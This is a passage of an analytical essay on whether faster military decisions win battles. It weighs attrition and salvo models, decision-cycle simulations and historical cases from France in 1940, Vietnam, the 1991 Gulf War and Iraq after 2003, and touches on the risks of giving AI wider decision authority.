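Records of real battles do little to show which of Lanchester's laws applies. The best-known success is J. H. Engel's 1954 fit of the square law to the American assault on the Japanese island of Iwo Jima in 1945. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the work and got an R² of 0.994, where 1 would be a perfect match to the daily number of American troops in action. But the linear law scored 0.90, and many mixtures of the laws scored above 0.99. The records also give Japanese strength only at the start and the end, which makes a good fit easier to get.

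In Engel's version, each Japanese defender inflicted about five times as many losses per day as each American. By the square law, 21,500 such defenders could match about 49,000 attackers. The United States landed 73,000 and won. The defenders presumably owed their high kill rate more to caves, tunnels and months of preparation than to fast decisions. The law treats that rate as constant, but when Stymfal calculated it day by day, it varied widely and drifted downward.

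Lanchester's laws do worse on larger battles. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted the Ardennes. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic laws fitted either battle particularly well or consistently outperformed the others. The Dupuy Institute, in *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), counted nine tests on battle data it had compiled, none of which established the square law. Some researchers found that the linear law fitted Kursk best, which would make a faster kill rate worth more than the square law implies.

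*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cuts the error in modeled German losses early in the battle of Kursk from 7 percent to less than half a percent. But a more flexible model will usually fit a known battle better, and the real test would be to predict a battle the modelers had not seen. The 22 percent figure is best taken as a reminder that greater numbers can make up for a lack of speed, not as a rate planners could use to trade one for the other.

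Lanchester treated fire as a steady stream, but anti-ship missiles arrive in a few large volleys, and then it can matter enormously who shoots first. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School modeled this in 1995. Suppose A attacking ships each fire m accurate missiles, D defending ships each shoot down s of them, and h hits put a ship out of action. The defenders then lose

$$\frac{mA - sD}{h}$$

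ships, up to the number they have. Take four ships on each side, with each ship firing four missiles, shooting down two, and surviving one hit but not two. The first volley puts (16 − 8)/2 = 4 ships out of action, which is the whole enemy fleet, and nobody is left to fire back. If both sides fire at once, both lose everything. A few minutes' delay could decide this battle. But if each ship can shoot down four missiles, the first volley achieves nothing. Firing first is also impossible for a fleet that hasn't found the enemy, however quickly its commander decides.

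### Speed against accuracy

None of these formulas includes mistakes. Suppose a force makes N decisions a day and gets a share q of them right. Each right decision gains G and each wrong one costs L, so the net value per day is

$$N\,[\,qG - (1-q)L\,]$$

Let a right decision be worth 1, and compare a slow force that is usually right with a fast one that errs more often:

| | An error costs 1 | An error costs 3 | An error costs 5 |
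|---|---|---|---|
| **10 decisions a day, 95% right** | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| **40 decisions a day, 80% right** | 24 | 8 | −8 |

The fast force makes 32 right decisions and eight wrong ones a day, while the slow force averages half a wrong decision a day. The fast force does much better when errors do little harm. The two forces do equally well when an error loses three times as much as a right decision gains, and the slow force does better when an error loses more than that.

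Once an error loses more than four times what a correct decision gains, the fast force would do better to make no decisions at all. If an error loses 5, the rule from the convoy example is to act only when more than about 83 percent certain, and this force is right only 80 percent of the time. Doubling its speed to 80 decisions a day would double its daily loss from 8 to 16.

Advocates of wider AI authority have two good replies. The first is that faster decisions need not be less accurate. If each correct decision adds 1 point and each error subtracts 5, a machine that made 40 decisions a day and got 95 percent of them right would still score 28 points a day. This argument against speed fails if software is at least as accurate as the officers it replaces, which has to be tested task by task.

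The other reply is that waiting can be a mistake too. While the slow force makes its 10 decisions, it leaves 30 unmade. If each unmade decision leads to a loss of more than half a unit, the fast force does better even when an error loses 5. Failing to decide about an incoming missile may lose a ship, but putting off a decision about a warehouse until tomorrow usually does little harm, because the warehouse will still be there.

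The formula also treats every error as independent, which understates the risk of using software. Forty officers tend to make different mistakes, while forty copies of one program may all make the same one. If all forty copies are wrong one day in five, they average eight errors a day, the same as if they made eight unrelated errors every day. The average therefore doesn't reflect the risk Johnson feared, that forty wrong strikes in one afternoon could start a war.

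### Supply

A force with 1,000 missiles that fires 50 a day runs out after 20 days. If faster decisions let it fire 100 a day, it runs out after 10 days, having hit the same number of targets. If its factories also deliver five missiles a day, the slower force lasts about 22 days and the faster one about 10.5. After that, each can fire only five a day, however quickly it makes decisions. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have shown that stocks are a limit in practice too.

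Using up a stock of weapons sooner is worthwhile if it stops the enemy from shooting back. In a simple example, the enemy has 100 launchers, and each fires one missile every morning. Blue has 100 weapons, strikes every afternoon, and destroys one launcher with each weapon. If Blue uses 10 weapons a day, the enemy fires 550 missiles before losing its last launcher. If Blue uses 50 a day, the enemy fires only 150, a reduction of 400 missiles, or nearly three-quarters.

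If the enemy has 1,000 launchers and Blue still has only 100 weapons, the enemy fires 27,550 missiles over 30 days against the slower campaign and 27,150 against the faster one. The faster campaign again prevents 400 launches, but that is now less than 2 percent of the total, and 900 launchers are still firing when Blue runs out of weapons. A fast opening therefore helps most when Blue has enough weapons to destroy all the launchers.

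The military historian Martin van Creveld made the fullest historical case for supply as a limit in *Supplying War* (1977), which covers campaigns from the seventeenth century to 1944. He argued that Erwin Rommel's difficulties in North Africa came less from ships lost in the Mediterranean than from the small Libyan ports and the long haul by truck to the front. Rommel was famous for quick decisions, but each quick advance made the haul longer. Van Creveld also criticized the Allied logisticians of 1944 for their cautious forecasts, which the armies exceeded by improvising as they advanced across France. Supply limits can be less strict than staff officers calculate, and a commander who never tests them will also miss opportunities.

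In 1962, the economist Kenneth Boulding argued that a country can bring less strength to bear the farther it fights from home, though he thought cheaper transport and long-range missiles were weakening this effect. Distance hardly matters in attacks on computer networks, where attackers don't have to move fuel to the front and deciding can take up most of the cycle. That may be why The Cipher Brief found its best evidence for machine speed there.

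### Models of rival decision cycles

Boyd cared most about a lead over the enemy's decision cycle, which none of these calculations includes. Researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and several universities have added that lead by combining Lanchester's equations with the Kuramoto model, which physicists use to describe how repeating processes, such as the flashing of fireflies, synchronize.

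These models treat each decision-maker as a clock hand that makes one full turn for each pass through the OODA loop. Each hand has its own natural speed, but members of the same side pull one another into step. A side can also try to stay a chosen distance ahead of the enemy in the loop.

Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, made the kill rates depend on who is ahead. Let Δ be the angle by which Blue's average hand leads Red's, and let $O_B$ and $O_R$ measure how well each side keeps in step, from 0 to 1. Then

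$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -r\,O_R\,\frac{1-\sin\Delta}{2}\,R, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = -b\,O_B\,\frac{1+\sin\Delta}{2}\,B$$

When neither side leads and each is perfectly in step internally, both fight at half their full kill rate. If Blue leads by a twelfth of a turn, it fights at three-quarters of its full rate and Red at one quarter. Under the square law, holding that lead would let Blue match a Red force with 73 percent more units. If Blue leads by a quarter of a turn, Red's kill rate falls to zero. The modelers chose these values, so the model is not evidence that a lead wins battles. It is more useful for studying how a side gains and loses a lead.

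In their first example, Blue and Red have equal numbers and weapons, but Blue has a strict hierarchy and Red a looser network with more connections. Red won over a wider range of settings because its extra connections made it more robust. When both sides tried to stay a quarter-turn ahead, neither could hold the lead, and Red won because it had got slightly ahead at the start. An early lead can therefore decide a battle even if it doesn't last, much as the first volley does in Hughes's model.

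The lead can also disappear as losses mount. In one battle, Blue won as long as casualties had no effect on command. When Ahern and colleagues let casualties weaken each side's ability to keep up with the enemy's decisions, Blue stayed narrowly ahead for most of the fight, until Red overtook and destroyed it. They also tried the opposite assumption, that losses make a side work harder to stay ahead. Many battles then ended in stalemate, and in one of them Red concentrated so hard on Blue that Red's own members fell out of step and its killing power collapsed.

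Coordination within a side helped only up to a point. In an example where both sides kept most of their troops away from the fighting, a well-coordinated side moved its reserves forward faster. But a side that focused too much on coordinating its own members reacted too slowly to the enemy. With Red's internal coordination set to zero, Blue did best at a setting of about 0.6 and began to lose above 1.

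The most favorable example for agility gives each side 13,750 troops. Red has all of its troops at the front, while Blue has only 2,500 there and must bring up the rest. With the right balance of coordination, movement and firepower, Blue wins even with slightly less lethal weapons. But the range of balances that produces this result is small, and Red does not try to get ahead in the decision cycle. The researchers also note that a side that can keep raising the lethality of its weapons will eventually beat a more agile opponent.

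Aiming for too big a lead can backfire. In *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators*, Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues (2020) modeled the decision cycles of Blue, Red and a neutral group called Green, without any combat. In one set of runs, Blue held a steady lead over Red when it aimed to be up to about 30 percent of a cycle ahead. Between about 30 and 43 percent, the relationship between the three groups never settled. Above that it settled again, but with Blue behind Green. That could hurt a government trying to win over a neutral population while fighting an insurgency, although the researchers point out that letting Green lead might also earn its trust.

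In *Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties*, McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how much decision speed matters compared with other factors. They let each side recruit replacements, added a neutral population, and varied many settings at once to see which best predicted a Blue victory. The two most important were Blue's ability to wear Red down and the rate at which Red replaced its losses. The difference in decision speed ranked in the middle.

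That result supports the skeptics, but it depends on how the researchers built the model. They named the first of those two settings "tactical agility", so it may include some of what Boyd meant by tempo. They also let being ahead or behind raise or lower a side's killing power by at most half, whereas in the model by Ahern and colleagues a lead could reduce the enemy's to zero. When they made fighting power depend more sharply on each side's internal coordination, that coordination rose in the ranking. In a simpler version with only two sides, a faster Blue could survive with a weaker attack than Red's, though Blue also recruited faster and Red was not trying to get ahead.

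*Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Decision Making in a Complex Sociophysical System* (Cullen, Alpcan and Kalloniatis, 2023) models two sides that choose their strategies in response to each other. The side that began with its resources concentrated at the edge of its network could usually keep fighting until it won. Staying ahead of the opponent's decisions became crucial when neither side had a large structural advantage. This suggests that speed matters most between well-matched opponents, as it does in Lanchester's equations when each side has 1,000 units.

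McLennan-Smith and colleagues admit that models of this kind are hard to validate. Lanchester's equations at least use quantities that armies record, such as troops and casualties. To test the newer models, someone would have to measure how far one headquarters is ahead of the other during a battle and check whether its troops kill more of the enemy when it is ahead.

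## Historical cases from France in 1940 to Iraq after 2003

Historians can make that measurement roughly, because armies record when commanders receive reports and issue orders. For any campaign, they can then compare how quickly each side made decisions, identify what else differed between the two sides, and ask what determined the result. The German defeat of France in 1940 is the campaign that best supports the advocates of speed.

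### France, 1940

Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940, and France signed an armistice six weeks later. The main German force drove through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in Belgium and Luxembourg. It crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, which cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

By 7 p.m. on 13 May, General Lafontaine, whose division was defending Sedan, had two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for a counterattack. He took nine hours to issue the order, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. The delay mattered because an attack that evening would have met mostly infantry. Few German tanks had crossed the river by daylight on 14 May, and the first tank regiment did not finish crossing until 8 a.m., according to a chapter by the West Point historian Robert Doughty in *Challenging the United States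 Symmetrically and Asymmetrically* (Matthews, 1998).

News also reached French commanders slowly. Farther north, Erwin Rommel's division got its first men over the river before midnight on 12 May. The French corps commander heard about it at 7 a.m., and the army commander did not know how serious it was until that evening, according to *The Sedan sector in detail*, from the same website.

Small Wars Journal's *A Policy of Defeat* explains that French officers had trained for "methodical battle", in which units moved between lines on a map to a strict timetable. German commanders tended to tell subordinates what to achieve and let them work out how. Both of the 10th Panzer Division's attempts to cross the Meuse east of Sedan stalled, but two squads, one led by a staff sergeant of engineers, got across and established a small bridgehead against more numerous French troops.

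Some of the French delay had little to do with decisions. The French 3rd Armored Division received orders at 4 p.m. on 12 May to move 60 kilometers toward the front, and its last vehicles arrived 38 hours later, according to Weapons and Warfare. Its heavy tanks needed refueling after about two hours on difficult ground. A quicker general could have started the move earlier, but the tanks would still have needed to refuel as often.

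The Germans were not fast at every level either. Doughty shows that they took months to settle on the Ardennes. Manstein began pressing for a stronger attack there in October 1939, but the high command did not study the idea in earnest until January, when an aircraft carrying part of the existing plan came down in Belgium and the Allies got hold of the papers. Once the attack had succeeded, Hitler tried to slow it. On 17 May the chief of the general staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that Hitler was frightened by his own success and wanted to pull on the reins. Much of the German speed came from officers at the front who withheld some information from their superiors. General Ewald von Kleist, who commanded the tank forces, had foreseen that Hitler would try to slow the attack. On the first night at the Meuse he reported that all three leading divisions were across and left out how badly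 two of them had fared.

Allied moves also helped those officers a good deal. On the day Germany attacked, the best French and British mobile forces set off for Belgium and the southern Netherlands, where they expected the main blow. A review on HistoryNet calls these advances brilliant maneuvers "for the wrong side". The Allies carried them out promptly, which took their armies away from Sedan sooner. Little more than two French regiments held the stretch of river the Germans attacked there.

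At Gembloux in Belgium on 14 and 15 May, good French divisions with plenty of artillery held off two German armored divisions. They then retreated because the breakthrough on the Meuse had exposed their flank. Intersec (2024), a security magazine, quotes the historian Jeffery Gunsburg's view that Gembloux was a fair test of whether the French army could withstand the German style of attack. If so, the French could survive slow command where they had put enough troops in the right place. Delays were much more dangerous at Sedan, where they had not done so.

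Luck also helped the Germans. On the first day a single Belgian company at Bodange held up the 1st Panzer Division. William Lind, an ally of Boyd quoted on the blog Isegoria, learned when he visited the area that such a company had stayed only because its orders to withdraw never arrived. At Sedan only one of the six main crossings succeeded immediately. Two days later, at Chagny, a French rifle company with some cavalry and antitank guns turned back most of the 1st Panzer Division's tanks, until German infantry threatened it from behind. That infantry was close to collapse. Heinz Guderian, the corps commander, recalled in his memoirs that the men had not rested properly since 9 May. When their officers objected to another attack, their colonel, Hermann Balck, said he would take the next village by himself, and they followed him.

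Guderian wrote that the success at Sedan struck him "almost as a miracle". The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser emphasizes how fragile that success was in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (English edition 2005), the fullest account of the campaign. According to the 2022 German edition, *Blitzkrieg-Legende*, Germany's leaders had expected battles lasting years and had planned their economy for them. Frieser calls the attack an act of desperation to escape a bad strategic position. But he also gives much of the credit to commanders who led from the front and seized chances without waiting for permission, so his book is hardly an argument against speed, though it does dispute the idea that Germany had found a formula for victory.

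Doughty thinks that losing a day at the Meuse could have been disastrous for the Germans, though they would probably still have won with heavier losses. That seems about right. The French got nine divisions moving toward the gap and might have sealed it if the German officers had been slower, but those officers would have met stronger reserves if the Allies had not marched into Belgium. Advocates of speed can also point to the German halt outside Dunkirk on 24 May, which gave the Allies time to organize the evacuation of about 338,000 men.

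### The quarrel over Boyd's history

German operations of this kind were among Boyd's main examples, so the quality of his sources affects the case for speed. In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), the Australian writer Stephen Robinson argues that Boyd relied on dishonest accounts of the war by German generals and by the British theorist Basil Liddell Hart, who tried to take credit for blitzkrieg. At conferences in 1979 and 1980, the group around Boyd questioned two retired generals, Friedrich von Mellenthin and Hermann Balck, who contradicted many of the group's ideas. Robinson accuses Boyd of carrying on as before and misleading his audiences.

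Ian Brown, who published a history of Boyd's influence on the Marines in 2018, answered Robinson in *Opportunity Lost* (2021). He accepts that Robinson's quotations from the conferences raise fair questions. But Robinson took Boyd's views from a 1978 version of Boyd's main briefing, which predates the conferences. The Marine Corps archive holds 33 versions of that briefing, including several later ones, and Brown counts 44 versions of Boyd's other briefings from after 1980. Brown also found a recording from around 1986 in which Boyd called one of Liddell Hart's books "a lot of garbage".

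Brown has the stronger argument about deceit, because a charge that Boyd knowingly ignored evidence has to rest on what he said after he saw it. Whether Boyd corrected his history is harder to settle, since he could have made new slides without changing his account of 1940. The dispute matters less than either writer's tone suggests, because Frieser and Doughty did not have to take the generals' memoirs on trust, and they also found that German officers at the front acted sooner than their opponents. Their work does rule out the idea that speed and shock won the campaign according to plan.

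### Igloo White in Vietnam

The United States lost the Vietnam War despite having the faster information system. Igloo White was a network of sensors that American aircraft dropped along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. Microphones and vibration detectors picked up passing trucks. Aircraft relayed the signals to computers at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where operators estimated a convoy's position and guided bombers to it.

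The historian Paul Edwards writes in *The Closed World* (1996) that the whole process normally took no more than five minutes, but only part of the campaign worked that way. According to a report on the 1970–71 dry season by Project CHECO, the Air Force's wartime history program, analysts combined the sensor data with photographs and sightings from the air, and sent the Air Force's regional headquarters a list of proposed targets each day. They also forecast traffic from recent truck movements, and the headquarters used the forecasts to plan its strikes. A separate program, Commando Bolt, sent aircraft against trucks directly from sensor readings.

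Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had estimated that the entire barrier, including fences, mines and troops, would cost about $1 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*. Edwards puts the cost of running Igloo White at nearly $1 billion a year.

The Air Force judged the campaign largely by the number of trucks it destroyed. For the 1970–71 dry season it first counted more than 16,000, then cut the figure to about 11,000. A Senate staff report in 1971 noted that the Air Force had claimed to destroy more trucks in a year than the American embassy in Laos believed existed in all of North Vietnam. Crews attacked mostly at night and assumed a truck was destroyed if they saw a hit, a fire or an explosion, but photographs taken the next day showed far too few wrecks to match the claims.

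The sensors could not show whether a strike had destroyed the trucks. If a string of sensors went quiet afterward, the trucks might have burned, or the drivers might have switched off their engines. The Americans could therefore bomb within minutes of a signal and still not know, months later, whether the bombing had worked. Meanwhile the North Vietnamese repaired the roads and built others around the damage. In March 1972 they invaded the South with hundreds of tanks and heavy artillery, some of which had come down the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

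Defenders of the program could say, surely correctly, that more supplies would have got through without the bombing. Igloo White also provides little evidence about how a fast system would perform with accurate information about its results. But it is good evidence that speed in one part of a kill chain does not make up for ignorance in another, and that an organization can mistake its own activity for success.

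### The Gulf War of 1991

American officers had a much better experience with technology in 1991, when an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait with six weeks of bombing and a 100-hour ground attack. Stephen Biddle, then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, studied the ground fighting in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the one-sided war of 1967.

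Biddle's main example is a fight on 26 February near a map line called 73 Easting. An American cavalry troop with nine M1 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles came upon part of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best force, in a sandstorm. The troop's captain, H. R. McMaster, attacked at once. In about 40 minutes the troop hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armored vehicles. One M1 destroyed its first three targets with three shots in under ten seconds. By the end of the battle, the Americans had destroyed 113 armored vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

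The Americans acted much faster, but Biddle lists many other differences. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which showed the Americans where to shoot and did nothing to stop the shells. They had laid almost no mines and barely used their artillery. Their forward outposts never reported the American approach, though a one-word radio message would have been enough. Weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to leave their tanks when they heard explosions, and many seem to have mistaken the first American shots for an air raid and run to the shelters.

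To separate these causes, Biddle used a computer simulation of the battle that researchers had built from detailed records. He changed a few conditions at a time and compared how many of the 68 American vehicles the Iraqis destroyed:

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the real battle | No warning | 5 |
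| As in the real battle | Poor positions | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | Neither | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| As in the real battle, but with a strung-out formation | Poor positions and no warning | More than 25 |

Thermal sights let American gunners see through the sandstorm and fire at tanks on the surface from farther away than the Iraqis could see. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground until its own crew spots a target, so the Americans would have had nothing to shoot at until they were close. Biddle concluded that the effects of technology and skill multiplied each other. New weapons made an enemy's mistakes far more damaging but helped much less against an enemy who made none.

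Biddle never varied how fast the Americans decided, so the simulation cannot measure how much their decision speed affected the outcome. Its closest test is a case in which McMaster's regiment lets its vehicles spread out on the long approach, as can happen when a unit hurries. The vehicles arrive a few at a time, and the regiment suffers more than ten times the losses.

Daryl Press replied that either better troops or better weapons would have been enough. He cited US Marines who fought off an Iraqi attack at Burqan without the newest equipment, and an American brigade at Wadi al Batin whose tanks won at close range. Biddle answered in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997) that the Marines at Burqan had mostly been defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. He added that at Wadi al Batin at least 76 Iraqi tanks shot so badly that they scored no more than 11 hits,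 yet they still knocked out four M1s.

Biddle also pointed out that Press was explaining why the victory was one-sided, while he himself was explaining why the coalition's losses were so low. He conceded that nobody had been surprised that the coalition won. His evidence therefore concerns the losses in a war that the coalition would very probably have won anyway, so on his account faster decisions could at most have reduced those losses.

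Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts, whose book on friction treats a lead in the decision cycle as a measure of advantage, wrote the reply to Biddle that came closest to the case for speed. They argued that air power had blinded the Iraqis while the coalition knew what was going on. They also complained that Biddle rested his case on a simulation of one short fight. Biddle objected that the simulation took up only eight of his 40 pages. He also noted that the Iraqis had moved about five divisions into the path of the main American attack after the ground war began, even though air power had supposedly blinded them. They had also fought poorly for years against Iran, which had posed no serious threat from the air. He added that Mahnken and Watts had not said what evidence would prove them wrong.

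Biddle is right that "situation awareness" explains too much if any defeat can count as a lack of it. But the crews he describes running from their tanks into air-raid shelters are a good example of what Boyd meant by a failure of orientation. An army can know enough to move five divisions in two days and still misread the first five minutes of a battle. Biddle's best evidence against Mahnken and Watts comes from exercises in the Mojave Desert, where American units with M1s regularly lost to a training force that imitated Soviet equipment. That force was highly skilled, but it also fought on the same ground all year.

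The war's last quick decision turned out badly. At the ceasefire talks on 3 March, Iraqi officers asked to keep flying helicopters, and General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, agreed on the spot. He later wrote that he found out why they had asked within weeks, when Saddam Hussein used helicopter gunships to help crush the uprisings that followed the war.

### The hunt for Scuds

During the same war Iraq fired nearly 90 Scud ballistic missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The crews drove their launchers out of hiding, fired, and left within minutes. Reaction time should have mattered most against this sort of target, and the coalition kept aircraft circling over the launch areas day and night.

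Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an independent study that the Air Force commissioned, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one. The crews had hit some decoys and some trucks that looked like launchers. Patrolling crews saw a launch or a launcher on 42 occasions, but they located the target well enough to release a weapon only eight times. Since the aircraft were already overhead, waiting for permission seldom delayed them. By the time they reached the spot, the vehicle had moved and hidden, and they could not find it in the dark.

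The hunt may still have helped by forcing missile crews to spend more time hiding. Iraq fired fewer missiles after the first week, although launches rose again near the end of the war. An advocate of AI could fairly say that modern sensors and software would search the desert much better than a pilot in 1991. That would be an improvement in finding targets, and faster decisions would be more useful once they were found.

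### Iraq after 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad on 9 April. American planners had emphasized speed, and many officers credited it with keeping the Iraqis from burning their oil fields, blowing up bridges and fortifying the capital. In *Toppling Saddam* (2004), Biddle and several colleagues at the US Army War College found little sign that Iraq had made serious preparations to do any of this, so a slower advance would probably have met much the same defense. They again attributed the low number of coalition casualties to poor Iraqi skills and advanced American weapons.

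Interviews with captured Iraqi leaders support a different argument for speed. The *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), an American military study of these interviews, describes a meeting on 2 April at which Raad al-Hamdani, a Republican Guard corps commander, learned that Saddam considered the advance from the south a trick and expected the real attack to come from Jordan. Al-Hamdani protested that the Americans had nearly reached him, but he had to send troops elsewhere. This again resembles Boyd's picture of a commander acting on an outdated view of events, and the quick American advance may have made the problem worse. But Saddam had spent years frightening his officers out of bringing him bad news, and he would have misread a slower invasion too.

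The United States won the invasion campaign in three weeks, but its force was too small to keep order in the country afterward. In May 2003 the American occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army after little debate in Washington, leaving several hundred thousand trained men without jobs. An insurgency grew through the summer, and the United States fought in Iraq for more than eight years.

American forces also tried to win the war by killing Iraq's leaders. In *Off Target* (2003), Human Rights Watch reported that the United States had acknowledged 50 air strikes on leaders during the invasion, and that none had killed its intended target. Some of the strikes were quick. On 7 April a bomber crew received the coordinates of a building in Baghdad where Saddam was thought to be, and dropped four 2,000-pound bombs on it 12 minutes later. Saddam survived, and Human Rights Watch estimated that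 the bombs killed 18 civilians.

Many of these strikes relied on signals from satellite phones, which gave a position only to within a radius of about 100 meters. A circle of that size covers more than three hectares and, in a city, may contain dozens of houses. The bombs were accurate enough to hit any one of them. Deciding in 12 minutes rather than 60 made it more likely that the person carrying the phone was still inside the circle, but it didn't help establish which house he was in or whether he was the intended target.

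The strongest evidence for speed in Iraq came later, from a special operations task force under General Stanley McChrystal. Its teams captured or killed an insurgent, searched his phone and papers, questioned any prisoners, and used what they learned to plan the next raid. At first, captured material could sit in bags for weeks before anyone read it. McChrystal brought analysts and raiders together, shared information widely and let junior officers approve more operations. In *Team of Teams* (2015), he reports that the task force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006.

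McChrystal had been approving strikes himself, sometimes just after waking, on the advice of people who knew more about them than he did. He moved that authority to officers nearer the information, who still decided each case. He had expected to lose some accuracy by speeding up decisions, but says they became better as well as faster. His account supports the idea that approval can be the bottleneck. However, he is describing his own command, and there is no way to check how many of the raids in Iraq went to the right house.

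By the summer of 2006 the task force was raiding about 17 times as often as it had two years earlier. That June it found Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, and an air strike killed him. Yet civilian deaths kept rising that year as Sunni and Shia militias fought each other. Deaths fell steeply only in the second half of 2007, and scholars still disagree about why.

Several things had changed by then. The United States had sent about 30,000 more troops, known as the surge, and had spread them among the population. Sunni tribes that had fought the Americans had turned against al-Qaeda in what was called the Awakening. Shia militias had driven Sunnis out of much of Baghdad, leaving fewer mixed neighborhoods to fight over, and the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr had ordered his militia to stand down in August. The journalist Bob Woodward, in *The War Within* (2008), gave much of the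 credit to secret methods of finding and killing insurgent leaders.

Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro tested some of these explanations in *Testing the Surge* (2012), using military records of violence in each area and interviews with 70 coalition officers. If sectarian expulsions had ended the violence, it should have fallen where the mixed neighborhoods had disappeared, but the local pattern did not fit this. In 24 of the 38 areas they compared, violence fell faster once local Sunni fighters had changed sides. They noted that Sunni groups tried to break with al-Qaeda before 2007 and failed for lack of protection. They concluded that the surge and the Awakening had each depended on the other.

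Critics replied in the same journal the next year. John Hagan and two fellow sociologists defended the importance of the expulsions. Jon Lindsay and Austin Long questioned how much the reinforcements had contributed in Anbar, the western province where the Awakening began. None of these scholars had a good way to isolate the effect of the raids, because the task force worked all over the country and kept its records secret. Still, the raids were already frequent while the violence was getting worse, which suggests that they were not sufficient on their own. They may well have weakened al-Qaeda enough that the tribes dared to turn on it.

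Lindsay saw some of this himself while serving with a special operations unit in Anbar in 2007 and 2008, an experience he describes in *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020). The unit's databases, briefings and habits were suited to hunting individual insurgents. By then, much of the province's politics ran through tribal leaders who had become American allies, but staff officers kept entering targets into their systems. People also spent a lot of time moving data between incompatible programs. Better software would have helped them find the next target, but it would have been more useful to ask whether the unit should still be working through a target list. Lindsay's account is one officer's view of a single headquarters, so it cannot show how common this was, but it does explain how a force could get faster at raiding without getting closer to a settlement.

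### Choosing the cases

A good case study can trace how a delay or a quick decision led to what happened next, as with the nine hours lost at Sedan. It can also disprove the claim that speed always wins. It cannot show how often the faster side wins, because historians and officers tend to pick wars with startling results, and few staff colleges teach campaigns in which a commander gained nothing by being quick.

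Germany's own generals were the first to draw the wrong lesson from their 1940 victory over France. Doughty recounts that they had studied their victory over Poland carefully and corrected its faults, but showed little interest in doing the same after France. They planned the 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union as a campaign of nine to 17 weeks, and expected trucks to carry supplies twice as far as their logisticians thought possible. Most of the commanders and methods were the same as the year before, and the early advances were even larger. Two years later, according to the analyst Franz-Stefan Gady, whom Intersec quotes, the Soviet and Western armies had artillery tactics that were more than a match for German armored attacks. Someone who took 1941–45 as the standard case would conclude that firepower and reserves matter more than speed.

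The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War* describes how American leaders presented the 1991 Gulf War as a model for future wars. Joseph Collins (1992) had warned that decision makers often learn badly from experience, and predicted that Desert Storm would become a benchmark, for better or worse.

Skeptics also select their cases, often citing Igloo White and the strikes on Iraqi leaders because they failed so completely. A critic who cites only these makes the same mistake as an enthusiast who cites only Sedan. Even experts who know past cases well can badly misjudge the next one. Before the ground war of 1991, many leading analysts published forecasts of coalition casualties, often by analogy with earlier wars in the Middle East. Biddle found that the most accurate forecast was too high by a factor of three, and that most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

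## Statistical studies of battles and wars

To avoid relying on hand-picked cases, researchers have collected data on hundreds of battles or wars and compared the winners with the losers. Their datasets cover troops, weapons, casualties, forms of government and sometimes a historian's opinion of the generals. The most widely used ones do not record how long anyone took to decide, and their closest substitutes are ratings of surprise, initiative, leadership and strategy. Studies based on these datasets can therefore show that other factors help armies win, but they can't show that decision speed doesn't help.

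### How armies fight

Most theories of victory credit numbers, technology or force employment (how an army uses its troops and weapons). According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), Biddle set out that division in *Military Power* (2004) and complained that the whole subject rested on weak evidence.

Biddle himself emphasized force employment. He argued that since about 1900, firepower has been too deadly for troops to survive long in the open. By 1918 the better armies had learned how to survive it. When attacking, they spread out, used cover and moved in small groups while artillery and machine guns pinned down the defenders. When defending, they hid, spread out over a deep zone and kept reserves behind it. Biddle called these methods the modern system. As weapons improved, armies that had not mastered it suffered more and more, but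 fights between two armies that had mastered it changed surprisingly little.

Biddle illustrated this with two battles. In March 1918 Germany attacked the British near the Somme with almost no tanks and advanced about 40 miles. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with more than 1,000 tanks, after a huge air bombardment, and stalled within three days. Going by the weapons alone, one would expect the opposite results. Biddle argued that the Germans succeeded in 1918 because they used the modern system against defenders who had put too many men at the front, while the British failed in 1944 because their tanks advanced in dense masses, with too little infantry, into a deep German defense.

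In Biddle's theory, attackers who hurry lose more men because they have less time to find cover and coordinate with their artillery, but going slowly gives the defender time to bring up reserves. Biddle was writing about the speed of movement, not of decisions. However, the modern system also relies on sergeants and lieutenants to choose their own routes and timing, and an admirer of Boyd could fairly call that fast decision-making.

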